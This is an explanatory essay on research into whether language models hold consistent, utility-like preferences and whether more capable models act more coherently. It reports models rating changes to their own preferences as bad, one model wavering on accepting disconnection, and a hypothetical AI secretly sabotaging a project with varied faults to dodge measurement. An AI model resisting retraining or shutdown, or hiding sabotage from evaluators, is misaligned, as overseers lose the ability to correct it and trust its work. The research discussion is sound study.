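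Wentworth added that if a prediction failed, biologists would probably have discovered something interesting, such as an unknown use for the resources. A commenter objected that this seemed to protect the theory from any evidence. Wentworth answered that this was also a prediction, and that if biologists investigated the anomaly and found nothing new, that would be strong evidence against expected utility theory. Another commenter said that if an engine seemed to break the laws of thermodynamics, he would similarly look for a hidden source of energy first, but enough such engines could change his mind.

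This answer is fair as long as the search for a hidden use can fail. Wentworth allowed for several exceptions. Cells sometimes burn energy to keep a concentration steady or to respond quickly, especially in the networks that carry signals, and they can't easily stop reactions that happen spontaneously. With enough exceptions like these, someone could excuse almost any waste. Biologists could guard against this by blocking one half of a loop and comparing the altered bacteria with ordinary ones, in conditions like those in which they evolved. If the altered bacteria did at least as well in all of them and better in some, the loop was a dominated strategy. If they did worse whenever the food supply changed suddenly, the experiment would show that the loop helps bacteria cope with such changes.

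Ngo thought this was a very useful example, and that collecting more like it was one of the most promising ways to resolve the disagreement between Yudkowsky and his critics. But a success would show only that natural selection removes waste from a cell's chemistry. The bacterium would satisfy the mathematics of utility without making any plans, so we couldn't infer from its efficiency whether an AI that satisfied the same mathematics would seek power.

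### A deep theory or a convenient description?

A convenient description can fit whatever an agent has already done, but it may have to be refitted whenever the agent does something new. If expected utility is a deep theory of intelligence, values estimated in one setting should predict choices in a very different one. For example, researchers could offer an AI system many choices between finishing one task and finishing another, and estimate how much it values each. They could then predict how much computing time it would spend finding out which task was likely to succeed. They would have to say before the test which results would count as failures.

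Testing expected utility also requires a rival prediction, such as that the system does whatever people did in similar situations in its training data. If this predicts the system's choices just as well, expected utility is still a correct description, but it adds no predictive power. The two theories are most likely to disagree in situations unlike anything in the training data, which are also the ones people worry about with advanced AI.

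Yudkowsky's view also implies that expected utility should describe AI systems better as they become able to solve harder and less familiar problems, because he thinks the hardest problems require deep patterns. In 2021 Ngo thought that systems could surpass people at science and still be as irregular as people. If so, the fit might improve slowly or not at all over the range of ability that matters.

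## Do language models have consistent preferences?

In 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued mostly about systems that nobody could examine. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since become good enough to question directly. A researcher can ask a model thousands of questions about what it would prefer, each in a fresh conversation so that no answer influences the next.

A language model's stated preferences may agree with one another, so that a utility function fits them, and they may stay the same when the questions are reworded. Even if both are true of every answer, the preferences could have no bearing on anything else the model does. Testing whether they guide its actions requires experiments in which the model does something other than state a preference.

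### Forced choices

Much of the later work responds to a study by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), *Utility Engineering*. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two of these at a time, labelled A and B, and asked it to reply with only the letter of the state of the world it would prefer. They usually ran each prompt ten times, because a model's answers can vary, and repeated each comparison with the outcomes in the opposite order. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so they began with a random selection and then concentrated on pairs that seemed close in value and had rarely come up.

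They then fitted a random-utility model, which assumes that the utility of each outcome varies a little from one occasion to the next. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a standard deviation σ(*x*), which measures how much its utility varies. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²) )

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of *z*, so Φ(0) is one half and Φ(1) is about 0.84. Suppose the fitted utilities have an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6 for $10,000, 0.5 and 0.8 for a car, and −0.5 and 0.6 for a kayak. The difference in averages between the money and the car is 1, and the square root is also 1, so the language model should choose the money over the car 84 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives 84 per cent for the car over the kayak, and Φ(2.36),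 or about 99 per cent, for the money over the kayak. If the language model usually chose the money over the car and the car over the kayak, but the kayak over the money, its majority choices would form a cycle and no set of averages could fit them.

Shah's objection that any behaviour fits some utility function doesn't apply here. The fitted model has only two numbers for each outcome and has to predict answers about many thousands of pairs of outcomes, including pairs the researchers held back from the fitting.

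*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) avoids the repetition by using the scores that a model gives to each possible one-word answer before it produces one. It describes these choices as quick associations rather than deliberate reasoning, and the same is presumably true of many of the one-letter answers in *Utility Engineering*.

### A habit of answering A

When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked option A, the first one listed, in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car in both when they lowered it to $1,000. They concluded that a model that always answers A, or always B, is expressing indifference, since the prompt allows only those two answers. Averaging over the two orders counts such answers as a 50–50 split, and they found that this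 made the fitted utilities considerably better at predicting other answers.

The example fits a preferential gap as well as it fits indifference, because an extra $7,000 is too large an improvement to distinguish them. If GPT-4o still answered A in both orders at $3,100 and $3,500, that would look more like a gap. The fitting procedure largely assumes completeness. It gives every outcome an average utility, which makes every pair comparable, so it can't record a gap. Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models are more decisive and treat this as a proxy for completeness, but an agent can be indifferent between many things and still have complete preferences.

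*Mind the Gap* (2026) studies how the format of a question affects the preferences it reveals. It lets models answer that two actions are equally good or that the choice depends on something else. This is closer to the distinction that matters, although the study excludes these answers when it ranks a model's preferences.

### More capable models agree with themselves more

Mazeika and colleagues report results for 18 models with publicly available weights and 5 proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured capability by each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. To measure transitivity, they calculated how often a model's preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a circle. Random answers would produce a circle a quarter of the time. As models grew, the rate fell sharply, to below 1 per cent for the largest, and the fitted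 utilities predicted answers steadily better.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) found a similar trend in 20 models, the most capable being GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models chose between questions of the kind people post on Quora. Circular preferences became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. Some of the weaker models strongly favoured whichever option was in a certain position, and leaving these models out weakened the correlation to −0.60. In a similar experiment with professional tasks, leaving out such models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

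When a model chooses an option because of its position, Mazeika and colleagues count the model as indifferent, while Wang and colleagues say that circular preferences are incoherent whether or not position causes them. Wang and colleagues have a point if the model does this across a range of prices. Suppose a model has $3,000 and takes whatever is listed first. Someone could sell it a car for $3,000 by listing the car first, then buy the car back for $2,900 by listing the money first. The model would have lost $100 and gained nothing.

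Expected utility also requires consistency about risk. Mazeika and colleagues treated lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, as further outcomes and estimated their utilities in the same way. If $100 has a utility of 1 and $0 has a utility of −1, this lottery should have a utility of 0. The average error, meaning the gap between a lottery's estimated utility and its expected utility, shrank as models became more capable. They also tested events whose probabilities the model had to supply itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the American presidency in 2028 should be the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the individual Democrats who might win. The error for these events also shrank with capability, and its correlation with exam score was about −0.68.

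In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the distances between utilities come from choices between lotteries, as in the example of the holiday in Bangkok. In this study they come from how often a model's choice between two outcomes changes, so agreement between the two scales isn't guaranteed. But a small average error doesn't rule out violations in particular cases. A model could do well on this test and still make both choices in Allais's puzzle.

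Another experiment tested whether models value things as means to an end. It used 20 small scenarios, each with two starting situations that could lead to a better or a worse result. If the better result is worth 1 and the worse one 0, a start that leads to the better result 70 per cent of the time should be worth 0.7, and one that leads to it 20 per cent of the time should be worth 0.2. More capable models came closer to this pattern. The fit was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, for example by making hard work reduce the chance of promotion.

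Finally, Mazeika and colleagues asked questions without listing any options, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities apply beyond the format used to estimate them, but they still failed to predict the model's choice in up to four cases out of ten, and the choices were hypothetical.

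Much of this consistency might come simply from models learning what people generally prefer. Nearly everyone would rather have a kayak than an asteroid impact, for example, and people's general preferences form a mostly transitive ranking. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities, which they suspect is due to overlapping training data. The preferences are also fairly easy to change. After the researchers trained a small Llama model on about 10,000 answers from a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

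But few people would admit to having some of the fitted preferences. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Critics focused on these findings.

### What happens when the question changes?

Mazeika and colleagues had tried to rule out effects of wording. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed much the same when the researchers asked the questions in seven languages, added typing errors, changed the phrasing, replaced A and B with other labels, or put the questions after long extracts from software projects.

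Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, got very different results when they surveyed models' cultural values. They gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion polls, and changed only whether the answer options began or ended with "very important", and whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries. In another experiment, the models rated cover letters that expressed contrasting cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions. So did changing the model's role in the prompt between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach.

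They then retested GPT-4o's valuation of lives in different countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When the scale had five points, with "No preference" in the middle, the model chose "No preference" for every pair of countries.

The results of the two sets of checks are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues varied how they presented the question but always required a choice, while Khan and colleagues varied which answers the model could give. A ranking can be stable across seven languages when the model has to choose, and still disappear when it is allowed to decline.

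It is less clear which answer to believe. Khan and colleagues conclude that the forced ranking is largely a product of the method. But "No preference" may also be a product of training, since developers have good reason to teach a chatbot to say that all lives are equal. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that the model might deny its bias if asked outright. The five-point test covered one model and one sensitive subject. It also used average ratings rather than exchange rates, so it doesn't show how GPT-4o would choose between 100 lives in one country and 10 in another. To decide between the two accounts, researchers would have to give the model a task in which it could favour one country without being asked about its preferences.

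In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) devised a harder test that keeps the forced choices. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote six variations on each, three that weakened whatever made it worth choosing and three that strengthened it. After discarding sets whose order was debatable, they had 100 ladders of seven steps, each consisting of an outcome and its variations ordered from weakest to strongest. They compared every step with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B, so the share of comparisons a step wins should never be lower than the share for the step below it.

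It often fell. The figures below are the percentages of comparisons in which the share of wins never dropped:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |

Letting the models reason through the question before answering made all of them more consistent. With reasoning, the smallest model was more consistent than either larger model without it. The largest model was less consistent than the middle one both with and without reasoning, which doesn't fit the idea that coherence simply grows with capability.

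The test is strict, because a drop from 50 to 48 per cent counts as a failure. A ladder has six upward steps, so a model with an independent 5 per cent chance of slipping at each would pass 0.95⁶ of the time, or about 74 per cent, which is what GPT-5.4 Mini achieved with reasoning. Slipping at about one step in five is enough to lower the pass rate to 25 per cent. But some comparisons are too easy to reveal anything, since a ladder that wins every time at every step also passes. The results show that even recent models have many small inconsistencies that a good overall fit can hide, but not that their preferences are random.

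### One ordering or several?

Studies also differ in how strictly they define a consistent ranking. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses two standards for ranking seven moral principles. The looser one requires a single ranking to match the model's majority answer on every pair, and the stricter one requires it to match at least 90 per cent of the answers on every pair. A model that follows one ranking in 60 per cent of conversations and the exact reverse in the other 40 per cent would meet the looser standard, even though that ranking would wrongly predict 40 per cent of its answers.

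Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that many models are mixtures of this kind. They tested seven models with public weights on four sets of 50 items. Two sets required judgements about which joke is funnier and which person a runaway car should hit. The other two were factual, covering the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes.

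Their test relies on a property of simple random-utility models. If *x* usually beats *y* and *y* usually beats *z*, then *x* should beat *z* at least as often as *x* beats *y*, and at least as often as *y* beats *z*. The language models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the researchers kept the prompt and the order of the options fixed. A mixture of several rankings, each internally consistent, often predicted held-out answers better than a single ranking. This is the voting paradox that Bales applied to company boards, occurring within a single language model.

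Chawla and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they present this as evidence against the approach in *Utility Engineering*. The rule holds if every outcome's utility is equally variable, but Mazeika and colleagues allow the variability to differ. If *x* is usually best but its utility varies widely, it may beat *z* only 75 per cent of the time while *y* beats *z* almost always. This breaks the rule even though the average utilities still form a single ranking. A circle of majority choices is stronger evidence against the approach, since neither utility model allows one. Chawla and colleagues give an example in which one language model chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

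The mixtures don't always represent competing values. On the factual questions, DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to have one ranking of cities by population that put Denver third and another that put it 41st. The model was confused about Denver's population, which isn't a matter of preference. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) similarly finds that no single utility function of the type it considers fits the numbers models give when judging the preferences of a person described to them. Inconsistent answers may therefore reflect a general weakness in making comparisons. Mixtures also aren't universal. Gemma 4 31B followed a single ranking in the runaway-car dilemmas, while the human answers split into three.

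A model's preferences can also depend on the character it is playing. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* identifies a direction in the internal activity of two models that tracks which tasks they choose, even as different prompts change their preferences. In one of the models, adjusting the activity along this direction changed its choices. According to a summary from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, the same direction works for very different characters, including an evil one whose preferences are mostly the reverse of the usual assistant's. These characters therefore seem to share a real mechanism for preferring things, even though their preferences differ.

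### Choices with consequences

In most of these experiments, the consequences of a model's choice never happen. In *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), models play a game in which the highest-scoring move comes with a period of shutdown, but a model that makes that move only reads about the shutdown. Wang and colleagues made the consequences real by requiring each model to do the task it chose.

In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures to Celsius. They chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones of similar output length, and the gap was wider in more capable models. In another experiment, models avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported similar measurements in recent system cards, the documents that developers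 publish about new models. The cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos cover preferences about how helpful, harmful, difficult or urgent a task is, and how much agency it involves.

These are good reasons to think that models have stable tendencies to choose some tasks over others. We don't know whether the choices involve a sacrifice by the model's own standards, even when they require more output, such as converting 20 extra temperatures. The experiments also give the model an explicit choice between two options, so they don't show what it does when nobody offers it a choice.

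Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), compare the trade-offs that models state with those their decisions imply. They ask a model how likely an outcome is and what it would decide, then work out how bad each kind of mistake would have to be for its decisions to be optimal. If a model recommends treatment whenever the probability of disease is above 20 per cent, it is acting as if missing a case is four times as bad as treating a healthy person, because the expected harms are then equal at 20 per cent (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). In a medical task, every model tested tended to state a higher ratio when asked directly than its decisions implied. The implied ratios also changed substantially when the prompt included a probability, even if it was the model's own earlier estimate, whereas an ideal agent's values would not change when it was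 reminded of its own estimate.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits preferences to models' answers and uses them to predict choices in the last round of several games, when there are no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money a model would end up with.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) is the most direct test of whether fitted utilities motivate a model. Zhou and Ackerman first repeated the method from *Utility Engineering* with seven newer models, and the utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out answers. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the study, reports that the stranger preferences also reappeared, such as valuing atheists and Muslims far above Christians.

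They then asked the same models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Other language models compared the two entries without being told which was which. If the models cared about the outcomes, they should have written better when the sponsor would fund one they had ranked highly.

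The models did not write better entries when the sponsor would fund an outcome they preferred. Across 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have written better entries, since those written after an instruction to try hard won 76.8 per cent of the time. They also seem to have noticed what the sponsor would fund, since entries written for an obviously harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no sponsor.

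A good assistant should arguably write equally well whoever benefits, so the models may have been acting on a stronger preference for doing what the user asks. If so, the fitted utilities leave out whatever determines how hard the model works. An agent that maximised the fitted function would have made the extra effort whenever a better essay might save more of the lives it valued, unless it strongly preferred to avoid effort.

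Preferences do seem to affect some behaviour. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, used models' preferences among entities to predict what they would do in other tasks. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the preferences predicted which donations models recommended and when they refused requests, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed. Recommending a donation is much more like stating a preference than writing a good essay is, so preferences may have less influence on tasks that are less like being asked for a preference.

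### Which finding does the ideal agent need?

The case for alarm depends on an AI having preferences that guide its actions. In another experiment from *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare various outcomes with futures in which one of the model's own preferences had reversed. Larger models were more inclined to rate such a future badly when the preference was strong. Ngo's reasoning about goals would lead us to expect this, since a capable agent loses by having its goals changed. But Mazeika and colleagues point out that the result doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes. A model may consistently say that it would dislike being altered and still do nothing when its developers retrain it.

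It still matters whether a model's answers agree with each other and stay the same when questions are reworded, because the ideal agent has one utility function for every situation. An AI whose preferences guided its actions but changed with each prompt might do a lot of damage, but we couldn't predict this by working out which actions would maximize a single utility function. The argument also requires preferences about results in the world beyond the current task. A model's dislike of alphabetical sorting can be stable and affect every choice it makes about sorting, without giving it much reason to acquire power.

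So far, the evidence for consistent preferences is stronger in models' stated choices than in their behavior, which matters more to the argument. Forced-choice answers fit utility functions well, and have tended to fit better in more capable models, but the fitted utilities have had little effect on how hard models work. That result is limited evidence about future systems, because Zhou and Ackerman's models wrote short texts for prizes they had little reason to believe in. Developers increasingly train models to complete long tasks, which could produce strong preferences about finishing the task that never show up in forced-choice questions about unrelated topics. To detect such preferences, researchers would have to estimate utilities from a model's behavior in one long task and test whether they predict its behavior in another.

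## Do more capable AI systems act more consistently?

We can't learn much about whether a model will behave the same way when it does the same job twice by asking what it prefers. If training removes wasteful behaviour, as Yudkowsky expects, more capable systems should look more like agents with a single consistent goal. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher now at Anthropic, which develops Claude, suspected the opposite. *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) proposes that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

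He used "coherence" to mean how well we can explain an agent's behaviour as the pursuit of one consistent set of goals, which is looser than satisfying von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Humans seem to be the cleverest creatures on the planet, but their goals change over time and they constantly sabotage themselves. He thought language models were similar. When one did something unexpected, it was almost never pursuing a clear goal instead of following its instructions, and a slightly different prompt could change what it did.

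If he is right, AI failures should look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. He thought people would also notice such failures sooner. An incoherent system shows its faults throughout development, while a coherent one with the wrong goal may seem cooperative until that goal conflicts with ours.

### A survey of sixty entities

Sohl-Dickstein tested his idea using the judgements of 14 researchers he knew, all of whom had worked in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 entities in all, made up of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis.

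Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, both among living creatures and among institutions and AI models. AI models also ranked as far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. The researchers mostly agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood the coherence question differently. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and its results suggestive. He also worried that an intelligent creature may look incoherent only because we can't follow its plans.

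Several readers objected that this idea of coherence favours simple things. One of Sohl-Dickstein's own diagrams uses a thermostat as its example of something extremely coherent and unintelligent. A thermostat seems to pursue a steady temperature as long as it is in an ordinary room. If someone leaves a window open in winter, it keeps the heating on, whereas a person who wanted a warm room would shut the window. Another reader imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree won't pull the lever when it is short of water. We can describe a tree's behaviour simply, but this doesn't make the tree good at getting what it needs.

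The result for institutions may also be due to how the list was made. People asked to name institutions will think of well-known ones, and an institution that was both foolish and disorganised would probably never have become well known. Without those, the foolish institutions on the list will tend to be well organised, even if intelligence and organisation are unrelated in general.

The survey also doesn't show that clever agents are less effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 90 per cent of it has an effectiveness of 9, while a less coherent agent with a capability of 100 that applies half of it has an effectiveness of 50. People are probably less coherent than sea anemones by the survey's standard, but they can still harm anemones.

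### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these judgements with a measurement. Sohl-Dickstein worked on this study too, which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The researchers gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts. Bias comes from the same mistake every time, and variance from mistakes that differ between attempts:

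Error = Bias² + Variance

They call the share of the error that is due to variance "error-incoherence":

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

Suppose two machines fill bags that should each hold 100 grams of tea. One alternates between 102 and 104 grams, and the other between 98 and 104. We square each bag's distance from 100 and take the average, which gives (4 + 16)/2 = 10 for both machines. But the errors have opposite compositions:

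| | Average bag | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 g and 104 g | 103 g | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 98 g and 104 g | 101 g | 1 | 9 | 10 | 90% |

The owner could largely fix the first machine by turning it down three grams. The same sort of adjustment would hardly help the second.

In the study's coding tasks, software tests check each program that a model writes, and each failed test counts as a mistake. If the model fails a test in a fraction *p* of its attempts, its error on that test is *p*, made up of a squared bias of *p*² and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The error-incoherence, which is the share of the error that comes from variance, is therefore 1 − *p*. The error is all bias on a test that the model always fails, and 90 per cent variance on a test that it fails in a tenth of its attempts.

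If a model's failure rate on a test falls from 50 to 10 per cent, its error-incoherence on that test therefore rises from 50 to 90 per cent, although anyone using the model would say it had become more consistent. Hägele and colleagues designed the measure to describe the kind of mistakes a model makes, regardless of how many it makes, and they say a better model can score higher on it. So a rise in error-incoherence doesn't mean a model has become more erratic overall.

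### Longer reasoning

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models, all from 2025 and much weaker than today's best systems. The tasks included difficult science questions from GPQA, general knowledge questions from MMLU, 500 real software problems from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers to almost every question, and they varied the worked examples in the prompt for the science and general knowledge questions. They used a somewhat different formula for multiple-choice questions, but a version based on squared errors gave similar results.

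Their most robust finding is that error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer on average. It was also higher on software problems where the models took more actions. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between accepting and refusing disconnection in almost every attempt.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain this pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues split attempts at the same question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but error-incoherence was much higher in the group with more reasoning.

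*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that longer attempts could produce more varied answers whoever is doing the reasoning. A short chain of plausible reasoning may justify only one or two of the answers to a question, while a longer chain could justify any of them. Another possibility is that a model reasons for longer when it is already undecided.

Another of the study's experiments suggests that longer reasoning doesn't itself make models erratic. When the researchers used the models' settings to allow more reasoning, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger allowance gives models more chance to backtrack and correct themselves. So unusually long reasoning seems to be a useful warning that a model might have answered differently on another attempt, but we shouldn't conclude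 that thinking longer makes it less consistent.

### Larger models

The results for model size are more mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, and compared models of different sizes within each group. Larger models made fewer mistakes in every group. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easiest questions but stayed about the same or rose on the hardest, though the researchers describe this last trend as noisy. Bias shrank with size at a similar rate in all groups, but variance shrank much more slowly on hard questions. The Gemma 3 and Llama 3 model families mostly followed the same pattern, except that Llama 3's error-incoherence did not rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

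Hägele and colleagues found the clearest increase in an artificial task. They trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. They then let each model take 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably.

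These small models always gave their most likely output, so the variation seems to come from the different starting points. If so, the experiment measures how evenly a model performs across problems, which isn't quite the same as how consistent it is when it repeats the same problem.

Hägele and colleagues also collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, while bias stayed the same. If the tea machine that alternates between 98 and 104 grams made errors that were independent from bag to bag, the average weight of nine bags would have a variance of 1 instead of 9, but its bias would still be one gram. The researchers note that this method is often impractical for an AI that acts in the world, since it can't average actions such as sending emails. But when people can repeat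 a task and average the results, they can reduce variance much more easily than bias.

### "Overstates its case"

The paper and its accompanying blog post drew a quick response on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objected first to the word "incoherence", which suggests confused or aimless behaviour in ordinary English but in the paper means the share of error due to variance. He imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It hardly ever makes a mistake, but it is extremely incoherent by this measure because almost all of its error is variance. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would be perfectly coherent, also by this measure.

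RobertM also thought the paper had emphasised the results that suited its theme. In most of the experiments, larger models had error-incoherence equal to or lower than that of smaller ones. With Gemma 3, for example, it fell as the models got larger in four of the five groups of questions. In the artificial task, the smallest models missed the bottom of the valley because they weren't able to find it. He argued that this kind of bias is very different from aiming for somewhere else, so we can learn little from it about a powerful AI with the wrong goal.

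Two of the researchers replied to him in the comments on his post. One agreed that the term had caused a lot of confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligent AI. He said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and listed kinds of coherence they hadn't studied, including whether the mistakes within a single attempt fit together. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout.

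The other researcher apologised for sloppy parts of the blog post but defended the paper. He thought the results on size showed that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make a model's errors more coherent. He also expected smarter models to be given longer tasks, where the effect of length is very robust. He would much prefer RobertM's imaginary model to one with the opposite split, because the mistakes of RobertM's model wouldn't add up to the same wrong goal in every copy. He trusted measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to superintelligence, since performance trends in small models have often continued in much larger ones.

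RobertM was right about the word, and the evidence on size supports only the weaker claim in the reply. Hägele and colleagues accept this in their revised blog post, which describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. The trends that have continued most reliably are in how much error a model makes, and we don't yet know whether trends in the composition of that error are as dependable.

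The study's reassurance is limited because Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers, so they think the models had been trained towards roughly the right objective. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model will learn to pursue it more accurately. Its variance will shrink, but the bias that the developers built in will remain. The researchers therefore recommend more work on mistakes in the training objective, which are also a long-standing worry about the ideal agent.

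### Does a consistent goal produce consistent mistakes?

Error-incoherence measures how consistently a system behaves when it repeats a task. Having one stable goal, as the ideal agent does, is a different property, and a system can have either one without the other.

A system can behave consistently without pursuing a goal. A pocket calculator with a faulty circuit makes the same mistake every time, and GPT-4o's highly repeatable habit of choosing whichever option came first didn't reflect any goal involving cars or money. An agent can also pursue a goal reliably while its individual actions vary. A taxi driver may take a different route to the airport each morning, depending on traffic. His turns alone would look erratic, but he always ends up at the airport. Thornley's proposed agent would choose at random between lives of different lengths, but would pursue paperclips competently in whichever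 life it gets.

Hägele and colleagues measure results, so they would count the taxi driver as consistent as long as they knew to check for arrival at the airport. Knowing which result to check is harder if an AI has a hidden goal. RobertM complained that the paper ignored the possibility that an AI deceives its developers. The researcher who defended the paper answered that such an AI fits easily into the framework, because consistently bringing about an outcome nobody wanted counts as bias.

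This answer works only if the researchers measure the outcome that the AI is pursuing. Suppose an AI tries to slow down a software project without raising suspicion by putting a subtle fault in a different part of the program on each attempt. A different test would fail each time, so the researchers would measure mostly variance, even though the AI pursued the same goal throughout. Nothing suggests that the models in the study were doing this, but high variance on a set of tests can't rule out a stable goal.

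An AI could also adopt a different bad goal on each attempt and pursue it very effectively throughout. Its behavior would vary a lot between attempts, but a single attempt might do serious damage. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to check whether a model's actions within an attempt support one another, a kind of consistency the study did not measure.

### Long tasks

A commenter on RobertM's post found it ridiculous to suggest that AI agents might be getting less coherent, because developers are competing to build agents that can stick to a task for longer. He was thinking of the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

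*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put this horizon at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. METR gives only a lower bound for Mythos because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It published newer figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but doesn't regard them as robust. The horizon is the time a person would need for the tasks, and the model may have finished much faster.

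Even so, completing such tasks takes a lot of consistency. Suppose a 16-hour task has 960 steps, one for each minute, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. To succeed half the time, the model has to get each step right with a probability of about 0.9993 (0.9993⁹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.5), which allows about one uncorrected mistake in 1,400 steps. A model that kept forgetting what it was doing, or undoing its own work, could not manage this.

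Long horizons are nevertheless compatible with the results in *The Hot Mess of AI*. A time horizon depends on how often a model succeeds, while error-incoherence describes its failures. A model that completes half of a set of tasks might fail the same ones every time, so that its error is all bias, or it might fail each task in half its attempts, so that half its error is variance. Both versions would have the same time horizon, and both could keep improving.

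It is less clear what this sustained effort shows about a model's own preferences. An electrician who spends two days rewiring a house keeps to one goal, but the goal is the owner's. If the owner changes her mind about the sockets, he moves them, and on Monday he starts on another house. Similarly, a model may organise thousands of actions around an assigned task and then drop that task as soon as someone assigns another. We can infer that the model can pursue a goal for a long time, but not that it would pursue the same goal without the instructions.

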